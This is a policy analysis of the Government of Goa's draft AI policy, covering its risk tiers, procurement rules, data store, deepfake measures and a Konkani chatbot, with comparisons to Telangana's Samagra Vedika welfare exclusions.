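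The draft also says that "approximately 300 fishing households" would benefit, which is almost certainly wrong. India's 2010 marine fisheries census counted 2,189 fishing families in Goa, about seven times as many. The figure may be missing a zero, or it may refer to a single project. A department that budgeted for training or devices for only 300 households would leave out most of the people it meant to help.

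Bad advice can do more harm in hospitals. The draft proposes diagnostic tools for district hospitals, which it calls "assistive, not autonomous", and software to rank telemedicine cases at local health centres by urgency. A doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis, but a wrong ranking is harder to correct because the doctor may not see a seriously ill patient for hours if the software puts them at the bottom of the queue. Tourists would get an assistant in Konkani, Hindi, English, Portuguese, Russian and German, and most of its mistakes would do less harm.

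### The shared data store

Many of these systems need data held by separate departments. The draft proposes Goa AI Kosh, a store of anonymised government datasets on land, fisheries, health, tourism, climate and transport. Departments would use common formats and update schedules, and a public catalogue would list the available datasets. Start-ups, researchers and other departments could connect their software directly to it without negotiating a new agreement each time.

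Anonymised data can help train a model, but some services need to identify individuals. Software that flags pupils at risk of dropping out might learn general patterns from the Kosh, but a school needs to know which child to help, so the department still has to process named records under the data protection rules.

Anonymising data is harder in a small state. A health dataset without names may contain only one 70-year-old with a rare cancer in a particular village, and the neighbours would know who it is. The draft requires a written method and an assessment of this risk for every release. It also promises "live data streams", where each new record can change the risk, so one assessment at the start would not be enough.

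A state chief data officer, of joint secretary rank or above, would run the Kosh, set the rules for sharing and lead compliance with the data protection act. The same officer would have to get departments to release data and stop them from releasing too much. It would be safer to give the second duty to someone who is not judged by how many datasets are published.

### Computing power and the rule for new systems

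The draft proposes a computing facility of about 100 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Goa would work with the central government's computing centre C-DAC, the IndiaAI Mission and approved cloud companies, so it would not have to maintain chips that soon become obsolete. Government agencies, start-ups and researchers would get cheaper access to computing power.

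The facility is due in the draft's last phase, between April 2028 and March 2029. The Konkani language model is due to enter government services before then, so its developers would need to find computing power elsewhere. Simpler uses could start before the facility is ready. Beskorovainyi reported that the Russian agency's complaint software runs on ordinary processors and classifies an appeal in under two seconds. Analysing video from many beaches at once would need far more computing power.

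From 2027, an "AI-by-Design" rule would apply to every new digital system the state commissions. A department would have to assess where prediction, automation or decision support could improve the service, and design the system's data so that AI could be added later. The department's AI nodal officer, the senior official who coordinates AI there, would have to approve an "AI Readiness Declaration" before the purchase could go ahead.

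Planning the data early is cheaper than rebuilding a system afterwards. But the assessment covers only where AI could help and does not require a comparison with a simpler fix, such as a shorter form or another clerk. The official who signs the declaration is also responsible for promoting AI in the department, and so has little reason to conclude that a system doesn't need AI.

The IT department is supposed to publish a checklist for the rule by 2027, as part of a guide to buying AI. The draft gives the guide's due date as 2027 in two places and 2029 in another. If the guide comes out in 2029, departments would have to follow the rule for up to two years without it.

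## The draft's rules for government use of AI

The buying guide is part of a wider set of rules in the Government of Goa's draft. The rules sort government AI systems into four risk tiers, ban some uses, and set conditions for systems that could affect a person's rights, health or income. Business Standard's account of the October policy mentions neither risk tiers nor safeguards, so it is unclear how many of these rules the government kept.

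### The four risk tiers

Under the draft, each department classifies every AI system it buys, builds or uses:

| Tier | What it covers | Examples in the draft | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Uses the state will not buy, run or allow in public functions it controls | Social scoring of citizens; untargeted mass scraping of biometric data; routine emotion recognition in schools and workplaces; fake intimate images; impersonating officials without authorisation and disclosure | A ban |
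| High | Systems that materially influence decisions on rights, entitlements, health, safety or legal standing | Triage and diagnosis in public hospitals; student assessment; scoring for benefits or subsidies; mining checks that trigger enforcement; police tools | Four conditions before use, then yearly outside audits |
| Medium | Operational systems that might affect safety or rights | Managing tourist crowds; traffic routing that affects emergency vehicles; checking building plans | No conditions specific to the tier |
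| Low | Internal analytics and productivity tools with no direct effect on citizens | None | Data protection and cybersecurity rules |

The line between high and medium risk matters most, because a department that classifies a system as medium risk avoids the four conditions. The draft's examples make that line unclear. The draft puts building-plan software in the medium tier, even though refusing a building permit affects an owner's legal rights, which fits the definition of high risk.

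Other planned uses are not on the list. A department could call complaint routing low-risk because the software only sorts files, even though a misfiled complaint can leave a road flooded for weeks. Chatbots, however, could be classified too strictly. The high-risk tier includes generative AI in public-facing services if it can produce "synthetic media", and elsewhere the draft counts text as synthetic media. On the widest reading, a chatbot that writes its own answers about office hours would need a full risk study, while software that recommends refusing a building permit would not.

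A Risk Classification Schedule is supposed to settle such cases by assigning specific uses to tiers. Until it exists, departments have to interpret the definitions themselves, and the draft names nobody to check their choices. Under the draft, departments are expected to have classified all their systems by December 2027.

### Four conditions for high-risk systems

Before putting a high-risk system into service, a department must have an approved AI Impact Assessment, a written study of the system's risks and how the department will reduce them. It must also have a Human Oversight Plan and must file documentation on the model and its data with the IT department. The system's security and logging must meet a "State AI Assurance Standard". Logging means recording what the system did so that someone can later trace how it reached a result.

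These conditions are sensible, but each lacks a detail that determines how strict it is. The draft doesn't specify who approves an impact assessment, so a department might approve its own. It doesn't define a Human Oversight Plan, even in its annexure of definitions. Standard forms for the documentation would become mandatory only between April 2027 and March 2028. The assurance standard appears nowhere else in the draft and has no due date.

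Under a strict reading, no department could launch a high-risk system until that standard exists. That reading is the safest, but it could delay useful hospital tools for a long time. An interim standard of a few pages, covering access controls and how long to keep logs, would avoid the delay.

The draft also leaves unclear whether the four conditions cover older systems. They apply before a system enters service, and the draft sets no date for assessing those already running. The drafters probably meant to include older systems, since departments must classify all their systems by the end of 2027. But classifying them would do little unless departments also assessed them.

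Once a system is running, the draft calls for checks on how well it works for different groups of people, and for monitoring of "model drift", the loss of accuracy when conditions change after training. Departments would also report incidents to a central registry. Outside firms would carry out the yearly audits, and extra audits after an incident, but the state would not choose its panel of auditors until the phase that begins in April 2027.

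### Enforcement through purchasing

The draft relies mainly on the state's buying power. Infotech Corporation of Goa, the state's technology procurement company, would include AI clauses in every tender and every agreement that adds a supplier to its approved list. The clauses would cover the system's risk tier, the impact assessment, documentation, audit rights and incident reporting. Any AI purchase above ₹10 lakh (1 million rupees) would also need a Technical Assessment Memorandum, whose contents the draft doesn't describe.

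The threat of withheld payment or a ban from future tenders gives suppliers a strong reason to comply, especially small firms that depend on government work.

The draft does little about departments that break the rules. It sets no specific penalty for officials who skip an impact assessment or ignore their own oversight plan, and in such cases the supplier may have done everything the contract required.

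Purchasing rules also don't cover software acquired without a tender. A department might build a tool itself, receive one free from the central government, or let staff paste case files into a public chatbot. The risk tiers still apply to those systems, but the procurement company has no contract through which to enforce them.

The ₹10 lakh threshold has a similar weakness, because price is a poor guide to risk. A cheap subscription that ranks welfare applicants could do more harm than an expensive system that schedules office cleaning. The other tender conditions apply at any price, so the memorandum is an extra check. Still, requiring the memorandum for every high-risk purchase would make more sense.

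To reduce the burden on suppliers, the draft would also accept audits aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such an audit can show that a company has good procedures for testing and fixing its products, but an auditor has to test a particular product on Goan cases to establish how often it wrongly rejects a Goan widow.

### What residents could rely on

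The draft's most useful protection in practice is a ban on using AI as "the sole basis for any adverse administrative decision". A person must review the case, and the government must explain the result. The clause appears in a chapter on urban management, but it makes most sense as a rule for every department, because it covers "any" adverse decision and the draft separately requires human oversight for welfare, healthcare and policing.

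Departments would also have to label content they make with generative AI, and chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI. These rules help people judge what they are reading, but they don't clearly cover a score shown to an official but not to the applicant. The duty to explain a decision should cover that case, provided the explanation mentions the score.

The draft would add a channel for AI complaints to the state's existing grievance system. It would track the number of complaints and how long they take to resolve, but it sets no deadline for a reply, although it does set deadlines for deepfake complaints. It also doesn't require a department to keep paying a benefit while it investigates a complaint, so a correct decision after six months may come too late for someone who needs the money for food.

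### A welfare benefit from start to finish

Suppose Goa's welfare department wants software to screen applications for a monthly pension for poor widows. The software would compare each application with vehicle, property and salary records and flag women who appear too well off to qualify.

The department could easily assign the risk tier, because the draft names benefit scoring as high-risk. It would then write an impact assessment, and a good one would test the software on old applications that staff have already checked by hand. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, including 500 from women who don't qualify. At a cautious setting, the software flags 400 of the 500, along with 190 women who do qualify, while at a more aggressive setting it flags 450, along with 475 who qualify.

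So the aggressive setting catches 50 more ineligible applicants but wrongly flags 285 more eligible widows. More than half of the women it flags would be entitled to the pension. The department has to choose between these settings, and the assessment is the place to record its choice and reasons.

The department then moves to the purchase, preparing the technical memorandum if the software costs more than ₹10 lakh. The procurement company issues the tender with the AI clauses, and bidders must accept audits to qualify. Before launch, the department files the documentation, checks the software's security and writes its oversight plan.

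The plan has to allow enough time for reviews. At the cautious setting, 590 women need one, which would take one officer about five weeks at 20 minutes each. If the department allows only two days, the officer will mostly agree with the software without properly reviewing the cases.

Suppose the software flags a widow because a man with her late husband's name owns a car. The officer can't reject her on that basis alone. A proper review would compare the car owner's address and date of birth with the husband's, and perhaps include a visit to her home. If the officer still refuses her, the explanation should identify the car so that she can show it belongs to someone else. She could use the complaints channel, and the department would record the false match as an incident.

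The yearly audit might find many such errors among people with common names. The state could then order the supplier to fix the matching and withhold payment until it does. But if the software worked as promised and the officer approved every flag without checking it, the department would be at fault, and the draft sets no penalty for departments.

### How Telangana's system excluded eligible families

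Something similar happened in Telangana, a southern state of more than 30 million people. Its government uses Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from as many as 30 databases into a profile of each resident. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), the system began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police. The state tried it on food subsidies that year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018.

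The difficult step is working out which records belong to the same person, since departments often spell the same name differently. Amnesty International (2024) explained the general method, in which software discards pairs of records that clearly don't match, scores the rest on how similar their names, addresses and other details are, and groups the likely matches. Someone has to set the score that counts as a match, and if it is too low, the software links records that belong to different people.

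Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, lost her food subsidy after such an error. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The system linked him to Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and families with a car do not qualify. The state had cancelled her ration card in 2016 and, because of the car, rejected her renewal application in 2021. The card had let the family buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 rupees in the market.

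Bee traced the car's real owner with help from a charity. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, but then refused her a card because of her family's income, which the Pulitzer Center reported was within the limit. She was still waiting in January 2024.

Her case was part of a dispute over 19 lakh (1.9 million) ration cards that Telangana had cancelled without a hearing. In April 2022, after a petition over the cancellations, the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field (Indian Kanoon, 2022). *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reported that the court told the state this was "not a luxury litigation". The News Minute reported that the state had used a computer algorithm and 17 parameters to cancel the cards, and that the judges wanted an explanation from its top civil servant.

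By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 requests for a fresh check and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. It had previously said that the system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person less than 5% of the time, and that it had corrected most of those errors.

The 7.5% figure shows that thousands of families were wrongly refused a food subsidy or lost the one they had, but it is not the software's error rate, because the software may not have caused every cancellation. The Caravan described a family whose fingerprints had repeatedly failed at a ration shop before they learned in 2019 that their card was cancelled, which suggests that biometric checks were part of the problem. The figure also excludes everyone who never asked for a fresh check. Many of them may have been ineligible, but others may not have known they could ask.

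Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's IT department, told the reporters that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika was "transparent and accountable". He also said departments had tested the system on samples and found it very accurate.

He has a point about corruption, which had long troubled India's welfare schemes. His claim of transparency is much weaker, because his own department refused to release the source code or even the data formats, saying that the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over them. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was still using the technology to take new applications.

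### Would Goa's draft have prevented it?

Goa's draft would have put Samagra Vedika in the high-risk tier and required an impact assessment before its use in welfare. The draft doesn't specify whether a system needs a new assessment when a department adopts it for a new purpose, as with Samagra Vedika, which police used before it was used in welfare. It should, because wrongly linking a man to a car has different consequences in a police search than in a decision about food aid.

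The ban on relying only on AI would probably have helped less than it seems. Telangana's officials were already allowed to overrule the system, but they had to provide reasons and evidence when they did. With a large pile of applications to process, it was much easier to just accept the result.

A Human Oversight Plan could reverse this by requiring evidence for each rejection. Such a plan is a practical way to follow the national AI guidelines, which, in a document from the Press Information Bureau, call for humans to keep "meaningful control" of AI systems wherever possible. The duty to explain would also have helped Bee, who had to find the car's registration number herself.

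Telangana also lacked audits, which Goa's draft only partly provides for. Amnesty International spent a year trying to test Samagra Vedika from outside. It couldn't get the system, so it planned to feed made-up records into a general product from the same supplier, but access cost too much. Goa's tender clauses would be a clear improvement because they would give the state a right to audit, though they would not extend that right to researchers or journalists.

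The draft also doesn't commit the government to publishing audit reports or impact assessments. Its annual public report would include a summary of risks, compliance with purchasing rules, and incident statistics. Anyone who wanted more would have to file a right-to-information request, and the law lets officials withhold trade secrets unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. A tender clause in which the supplier agrees to publication would remove most of that obstacle.

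A different failure occurred in Haryana, in northern India, where the state's family database wrongly listed thousands of people as dead and they lost their pensions, according to The Reporters' Collective. Goa's rules might not cover a case like this. The draft defines an AI system as one that "infers from inputs", and a program that only looks up a name in a death register may not count, even though the pensioner would lose just as much money. A rule covering any automated check that can stop a benefit would protect people better than one limited to AI systems.

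### Who would supervise the departments

The draft divides the work among several bodies, most of which would both promote AI and supervise it:

| Body | Promoting AI | Supervising AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | Approves budgets and reviews progress | Issues guidelines |
| IT department | Coordinates AI projects and runs support schemes | Receives system documentation, publishes the ethics code, monitors and reports |
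| AI officer in each department | Coordinates adoption and writes a yearly adoption plan | Ensures the department follows the policy |
| Non-profit company | Runs the start-up lab, hackathon and summit, and manages the path from pilot to government use | None |
| Infotech Corporation of Goa | None specified | Puts AI conditions into tenders |

The council would be the highest body and would meet at least once a quarter. In its May editorial, The Goan (2026) argued that the council would need real authority and adequate resources. The draft gives the council influence over money but no express power to suspend an AI system, and doesn't provide for the council to receive impact assessments or audit findings. The chief minister, who would normally chair the council, could still stop a project if he chose to.

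Most of the daily supervision would therefore fall to the IT department, which wrote the policy and would also write the yearly reports on how the whole programme is doing. The draft calls for yearly targets for the number of AI systems running across government, so if the department halted a system because of a serious fault, it would also lower its own results against those targets.

Goa's shortage of AI specialists is a reason to share technical staff, but it doesn't justify letting the department that wants a project to succeed also decide whether it is safe. The case for combining the two roles is that a separate regulator in such a small state might lack the staff to understand what it was inspecting. Other states also combine them. A Maharashtra committee coordinates AI projects, helps arrange partnerships with AI companies and reviews progress every quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's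 *Maharashtra Govt Sets Up 3-Tier Panels to Oversee AI Policy, Approve Incentives* (2026).

Outside auditors would provide some independence, unless the IT department chooses them, pays them and keeps their findings private. The draft leaves all three points open. It also provides for outside evaluations of the main programmes in years two and four, but the policy would expire after year three. A small panel from outside the department with the power to reject an impact assessment would be an inexpensive improvement.

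### Contradictions in the text

The Goa AI Authority may have been intended as that independent check. It would publish the risk schedule and the purchasing framework, and keep a register of impact assessments for systems that can make deepfakes. The budget chapter provides for its staff, including legal and technical experts. But the chapter on institutions omits the Authority, so the draft doesn't specify who would lead it or whether it would answer to the IT department.

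The budget line suggests that the drafters wanted the Authority to be an office with its own staff. Under the timetable, the government would create it by executive order in 2026, and that order would have to define how independent it is. A later government could still abolish the Authority with another order, since no statute would protect it. Until the Authority exists, the IT department would most likely do its work.

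The September 2026 deadline for the risk schedule and a working assessment process passed before the policy's October launch. The deadline made more sense in April, when Khaunte was still promising a final policy within 100 days of 13 March, or by 21 June. That would have left just over three months, including 45 to 60 days of consultation on the schedule. The same interval from the October launch would end on 31 January 2027. The government could start assessments earlier by instructing departments directly, without waiting for the schedule.

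Another date in the draft is a typing error. The draft lists the second phase as starting in January 2026, but the first phase starts in April 2026. January 2027 would fit the sequence.

The draft gives both 2027 and 2029 as dates for the procurement toolkit. The earlier date is more convincing, because every department is supposed to have adopted the toolkit by then, and the toolkit is supposed to include the checklist for new digital systems. The 2029 date may be left over from an earlier version. Purchasing rules could come sooner, because the draft also lists an "AI Procurement Schedule", due in 2026, which would contain the conditions for tenders. The draft doesn't explain how this schedule differs from the toolkit or from the Authority's purchasing framework, and one document could probably replace all three.

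The purchasing framework also includes "monitoring compliance with the GDPR and AI Act". These European Union laws on data protection and AI don't generally govern an Indian department serving people in India, though they might cover a few services, such as a tourist app that Goa offers to people who are still in Germany. For everything else, the phrase looks borrowed from a European guide. Elsewhere the draft names India's data protection act as the binding minimum, so the most sensible interpretation is that the European laws are a source of good practice. If a tender demanded full compliance with them, small Goan firms would face a large legal bill, and no Indian regulator would check the result.

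The draft's ban on mass surveillance conflicts with its plan to use AI to monitor camera feeds from busy beaches. An annexure comparing Goa with Gujarat words the ban more narrowly, prohibiting mass surveillance "without lawful basis, proportionality, and documented human oversight". Under that wording, the state could monitor a whole beach if it had a legal basis, kept the system proportionate to the danger and documented human oversight of it.

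The two plans are compatible if the cameras detect events without identifying anyone. Software can detect that a person is struggling in the water without identifying them. Matching every face on the beach against a police database would identify people, and it is hard to see what purpose the ban serves if it allows that. The draft doesn't make this distinction for beaches. The risk tier is also uncertain, because the draft gives crowd management as a medium-risk example but treats police tools as high-risk, and the same camera could serve both purposes. The safest course would be to treat the whole system as high-risk and rule out face recognition in the tender.

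## The draft's measures against deepfakes

The Government of Goa's draft devotes seven of its roughly forty pages to deepfakes, which it defines as AI-made or AI-altered media that misrepresents a real person or event. Its final chapter deals mostly with AI that other people might use against Goans, whereas its purchasing rules and risk tiers cover AI that the state itself uses.

The draft gives deepfakes a lot of space for a policy on public services, but the police, the tourism board and election officials would all have to respond to a convincing fake. The first risk it lists is commercial, because a false video of a crime on a Goan beach could put visitors off. The draft treats intimate images made without consent as the most urgent problem. It also lists fake statements by candidates, distortions of Goan culture, fraud with cloned voices, and impersonation of officials. Khaunte told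 The Goan, "Citizen safety, especially for women, will be non-negotiable".

The draft gives no figures for deepfake complaints in Goa, so it is hard to tell how common these problems are there. Fraud, at least, is a recognised national problem. In June 2026 the central home ministry warned that criminals were using deepfake videos and invented identities to attack financial systems, according to IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026).

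### Labels, signed records and watermarks

The duty to label AI-made content would cover any press release, video or ministerial statement that a department produces or edits with generative AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours*, India's national labelling rules exempt routine edits made in good faith. The draft has no such exception, so an official who used a chatbot to shorten a notice about a water cut would have to label it. If half of all notices carry the label, people will probably stop paying attention to it.

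Where feasible, departments would also attach a signed record under C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. It works roughly like this:

1. The editing software writes a record of how it made the file, including any use of AI.
2. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. The department signs the record and the hash with a private digital key, and the software stores the result in the file.
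4. A viewer's app recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, nobody has altered the file since the department signed it.

The record is easy to lose, so its absence does not show whether a file is genuine. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many apps discard such data when they compress a video. The Washington Post (2025), in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, tested an AI-made video that carried a C2PA record, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of where it came from.

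The draft would require any generative system that the state buys to support watermarks and metadata tags. Watermarks are harder to lose than metadata tags because watermarking software makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can find, often even after compression.

Neither measure would do much about the chapter's main threats, because a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague won't use Goa's software. The draft requires a signed record only for AI-made or AI-edited material, so a real video and a convincing fake could both lack one. Signed records would be more useful if departments also signed their genuine recordings, because a voter could then check whether a video of the chief minister came from his office.

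The draft also bans state bodies and their suppliers from attributing invented statements to real people without those people's informed consent. The ban would stop a department from faking an opposition leader's speech, but it wouldn't apply to a political party, since a party isn't a state body.

### A victim's complaint

The draft would set up a Deepfake Victim Support Desk at the Goa State Cyber Cell. Victims could reach the desk through the national cybercrime helpline (1930) or website. It would have women officers for cases such as fake nude images of women posted on social networks.

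The desk would have until Tuesday morning to acknowledge her complaint and until Wednesday morning to ask the platform to remove the image. It would have to update her on the investigation by the following Monday. She would get immediate access to legal aid through the state's legal services authority, and a referral to counselling where appropriate.

A victim would not have to reveal her identity publicly to get help, file a complaint or go to court, though the police would still need to know who she is. A yearly Deepfake Harm Report would break cases down by type of harm, platform and victims' demographics. As with the shared data store, figures for very small groups could identify people, so the police should merge those groups before publishing.

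The draft's deadlines are slow next to the ones that national rules set for platforms:

| Step | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the complaint (draft) | Cyber cell | 24 hours |
| Ask the platform to remove the content (draft) | Cyber cell | 48 hours |
| Update the victim (draft) | Cyber cell | 7 days |
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or official notice (national rules) | Platform | 3 hours |
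| Act on a user's complaint about an intimate or morphed image (national rules) | Platform | 2 hours |

If the desk used its full 48 hours and then sent a formal notice, the image could stay up until noon on Wednesday. If the woman complained to the platform herself as soon as she saw it, the platform's deadline would be 11 a.m. on Monday. The draft doesn't mention this two-hour rule. The desk could help her most by explaining it in the first call or by filing the complaint for her, which the national rules allow. A police notice would then be the backup if the platform missed its deadline or rejected her complaint.

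Another part of the draft may set a shorter limit for intimate images. A separate Rapid Response Protocol would create a "24-hour escalation pathway" to platforms for these images, electoral fakes and impersonation of state officials. The phrase could mean that requests go out within 24 hours, or only that someone is on duty day and night.

The state would track the median time from complaint to takedown request. The time from complaint to the image's removal would be a better measure, because the desk could send every request promptly while platforms ignored half of them.

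The police could use existing laws on identity theft, sexually explicit material and defamation to investigate the person who made the image. The draft also expects them to register criminal cases under the data protection act, but that act has only financial penalties and creates no crimes.

These measures do little against a scam call in a cloned voice, because there is no post to remove. Against fraud, the draft relies more on school lessons, campaigns for women, older people and rural communities, and a five-language safety leaflet for tourists.

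### What the national rules require

The draft wrongly dates the three-hour rule to November 2025. The central government introduced the limit in an amendment to its IT rules that it notified on 10 February 2026 and brought into force on 20 February, according to *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers from the central IT ministry, MeitY. The previous limit was 36 hours. The three-hour limit was not in the version of this amendment that the ministry published in October 2025, according to Telecomlive's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful, hurtful’ content within three hours*. The government also amended the rules in November 2025, but Digital India, a central government programme, describes that change as a set of safeguards to make removals transparent, proportionate and accountable.

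The draft probably merges the two amendments. It also calls the labelling duties "Significant Grievance Indicator provisions". This looks like a wrong guess at what SGI stands for, which in the rules is "synthetically generated information".

The draft also describes the three-hour limit too narrowly, as a duty of the largest social networks and the main tool for removing deepfakes. The limit applies to online intermediaries generally and, as Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* explains, covers all kinds of unlawful content. The three hours start when the platform receives a court order or a written, reasoned notice from an authorised government officer.

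India's national labelling rules cover realistic audio and images but not AI-written text, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*. Goa's definition of a deepfake includes text, so a forged written statement from a health officer would count as a deepfake under the draft but wouldn't need a label under the national rules. A platform might still have to remove the statement if it were unlawful.

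A three-hour removal deadline is good for victims but gives a platform little time to check whether a government notice is right. Under the draft, Goa would ask for quick removal of deepfakes that target public officials or "tourism infrastructure". An official could wrongly apply this to a genuine video of sewage on a beach or an obvious joke about a minister. A closing note in the draft protects satire and other lawful, clearly disclosed creative work. Publishing the number of removal requests officials make about themselves would be a useful check.

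### Why Goa can only ask

The draft treats platform regulation as a matter for the central government, but it also includes plans for a State Directive on Synthetic Media with "specific obligations" for "content platforms operating in Goa". If those obligations go beyond national law, platforms could treat them as voluntary.

Goa has a stronger option in the three-hour limit, which applies to notices from the "appropriate government", in the words of Outlook Money's *Govt tightens AI content rules*. On some subjects that can be a state. But since November 2025 these notices have had to come from a senior officer, which for the police means a deputy inspector general or above with special authorisation. In May, the central information ministry published a notification in The Gazette of India (2026) on issuing its own notices. The draft names no such officer for Goa. An email from a junior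 officer at the support desk would probably not trigger the three-hour limit, so the desk would need someone senior who can sign notices at night and on weekends. It would also need access to SAHYOG, the central portal for removal notices that *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) describes.

The bigger problem for elections is timing, because both the directive and the Rapid Response Protocol could arrive after the next assembly vote. The assembly's term ends in March 2027, but the directive isn't due until the second quarter of 2027, and the protocol is due sometime that year. The draft's model is Kerala, where the State Election Commission requires labels on AI-made election content and removal of deepfakes within three hours. Kerala has applied those rules to local polls, but the national Election Commission runs assembly elections, so Goa could not simply copy Kerala's rules for 2027.

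The national rules may change again. In October, central IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with deepfakes as a major focus, according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

### How far police could trust a detector

The draft would have the state buy or develop a deepfake detection tool for the cyber cell by 2027. Such software learns from examples of real and fake media, checks for traces such as unnatural textures or lip movements that don't match the speech, and gives each file a score. It tends to do worse on fakes made with newer tools, and compression can erase the traces.

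Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected media that people had shared online in 2024, including 45 hours of video and material in 52 languages, and tested leading open-source deepfake detectors on it. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fake from real media, scores were 50% lower for video than on older test sets, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

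Generators and detectors have both changed since 2024, so those figures are a rough guide at best. Retraining on the newer fakes improved the detectors, which suggests that Goa should pay for regular updates after buying a detector. It should also test any tool on Konkani speech and on clips sent through WhatsApp.

Even a fairly good detector could mislead the police. Suppose the cyber cell receives 100 suspicious clips, 80 of them fake, and the tool misses one fake in five and wrongly flags three of the 20 genuine clips. It would label 33 clips genuine, but 16 of them would be fake. An officer who closed the case on each of those 33 clips would turn away 16 people with valid complaints.

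Flagging a genuine recording as fake is as serious an error as passing a deepfake as genuine. If the recording shows an assault, the error gives the attacker a defence. The draft sensibly classes detectors as high-risk when police use them to authenticate evidence or identify suspects. It is less clear whether this covers using them to sort complaints, where a wrong score could end a case before anyone treats the clip as evidence. In both uses, an examiner should treat the score as a lead, check the original file and trace who first posted it.

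The desk shouldn't wait for a detector before acting on an intimate image. The two-hour rule applies whether the image is real or fake, and the woman in Margao needs it removed either way.

Goa may not have to buy a commercial deepfake detector. According to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026), the central government has approved 13 projects on deepfake detection, including Saakshya, from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, and a voice deepfake detector from IIT Kharagpur.

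### Deepfakes in the October policy

It is unclear whether the October policy includes any of these measures. Business Standard's account mentions none. NDTV's *In Final Stage, Under Review* reports that Khaunte said before the launch that the revised policy would address deepfakes, synthetic media, scams and fraud, but it does not link this to any particular measure in the draft.

He also described a proposed Deepfake Resilience Cell, which Goa was still developing with the Data Security Council of India, an industry body. The resilience cell would work on awareness, detection, training and complaints. The draft does not include it and gives much of that work to the cyber cell. If the government sets up both, it will have to decide which one a victim should call.

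## Serving citizens in Konkani: the chatbot and the language model

A Goan reporting a deepfake or applying for a pension may want to do it in Konkani. GoaOnline is the obvious place for the state to offer that. The portal had recorded 19.9 lakh (1.99 million) transactions by March 2026, according to ThePrint. If that is a running total, it averages about two per registered user. Many people probably visit once or twice for a certificate or licence and never learn the menus, so a chatbot could help them a lot if it can interpret their requests.

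### The chatbot on GoaOnline

GoaOnline already has an AI chatbot, which the state had "recently rolled out to assist citizens" by March, according to The Goan's *Govt moves to position State as AI innovation hub*. The government doesn't appear to have published which languages the chatbot handles or whether it can do more than answer general questions.

In its draft, dated a month later, the Government of Goa promises a chatbot in Konkani, Hindi and English on the same portal by 2027. This suggests the existing chatbot lacks at least one of those languages, most likely Konkani, although the drafters may just have kept an old target.

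The draft also lists a multilingual chatbot for tracking applications and supporting investors, which is a harder job than explaining procedures. Software can explain how to apply for an income certificate using only public information, but it has to confirm a woman's identity and look up the department's records to tell her where her own application is. A tracking error might show her someone else's file, whereas an error in explaining the procedure might give her an old fee. The draft doesn't specify whether the GoaOnline chatbot would both explain procedures and track applications.

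### Why Konkani is difficult for AI

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and very little online writing is in Konkani. Even Hindi is short of text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat, compares a web collection of over 14 trillion English words with a similar one of about 11 billion Hindi words. Konkani has around 3 million speakers, a tiny fraction of the number who speak Hindi. *A Breadth-First Catalog of Text Processing, Speech Processing and Multimodal Research* (2025) found only five recent research papers on Konkani.

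People also write Konkani in several scripts, which splits this small supply of text further. Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, is the official one in Goa. Many Goans use Roman script, known as Romi, and many speakers in Karnataka use Kannada script. Some communities have also used Malayalam and Perso-Arabic scripts. The word for water is "udok" in Roman script and "उदक" in Devanagari. The two spellings share no characters, so a model has to learn from examples that they are the same word.

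Converting all text into one script has limited benefit. *Konkani LLM* (Fernandes and Patkar, 2026) reports that in a pilot at Don Bosco College of Engineering in Goa, automatic conversion introduced phonetic errors that clashed with how people speak.

When replying in Devanagari, a model may start in Konkani and drift into Marathi, because the two languages are closely related and Marathi has far more text online. Konkani dialects also differ between north and south Goa, between religious communities, and between Goa and Mangaluru in Karnataka. A speech system trained on recordings of newsreaders could easily misrecognise the words of a fisherman from Salcete.

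### The dispute over Roman script

Goa's assembly passed the Official Language Act on 4 February 1987, a date the state still marks each year (Government of Goa, *Konkani Official Language Day Celebrated*, 2026). The law made Konkani in the Devanagari script the official language. Missionaries began writing Konkani in Roman letters, or Romi, under Portuguese rule, and many Catholic Goans still read it that way in prayer books, songs and scripts for *tiatr*, the state's popular theatre. Supporters of Romi argue that the law treats their written language as second-class, and they want it to give their script equal status. Supporters of a single script reply that a small language needs one standard for schools and offices, and that Devanagari connects Konkani to other Indian languages.

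The government can run a good chatbot without settling this dispute. The law's choice of script doesn't appear to stop a department from offering a Roman-script copy alongside the official text. A chatbot could accept questions in either script and reply in the one the person used. If it accepted only Devanagari, it would shut out some native Konkani speakers, including people who type the language in Roman letters on their phones. A voice service would avoid the problem except when it had to send a written reply or a form.

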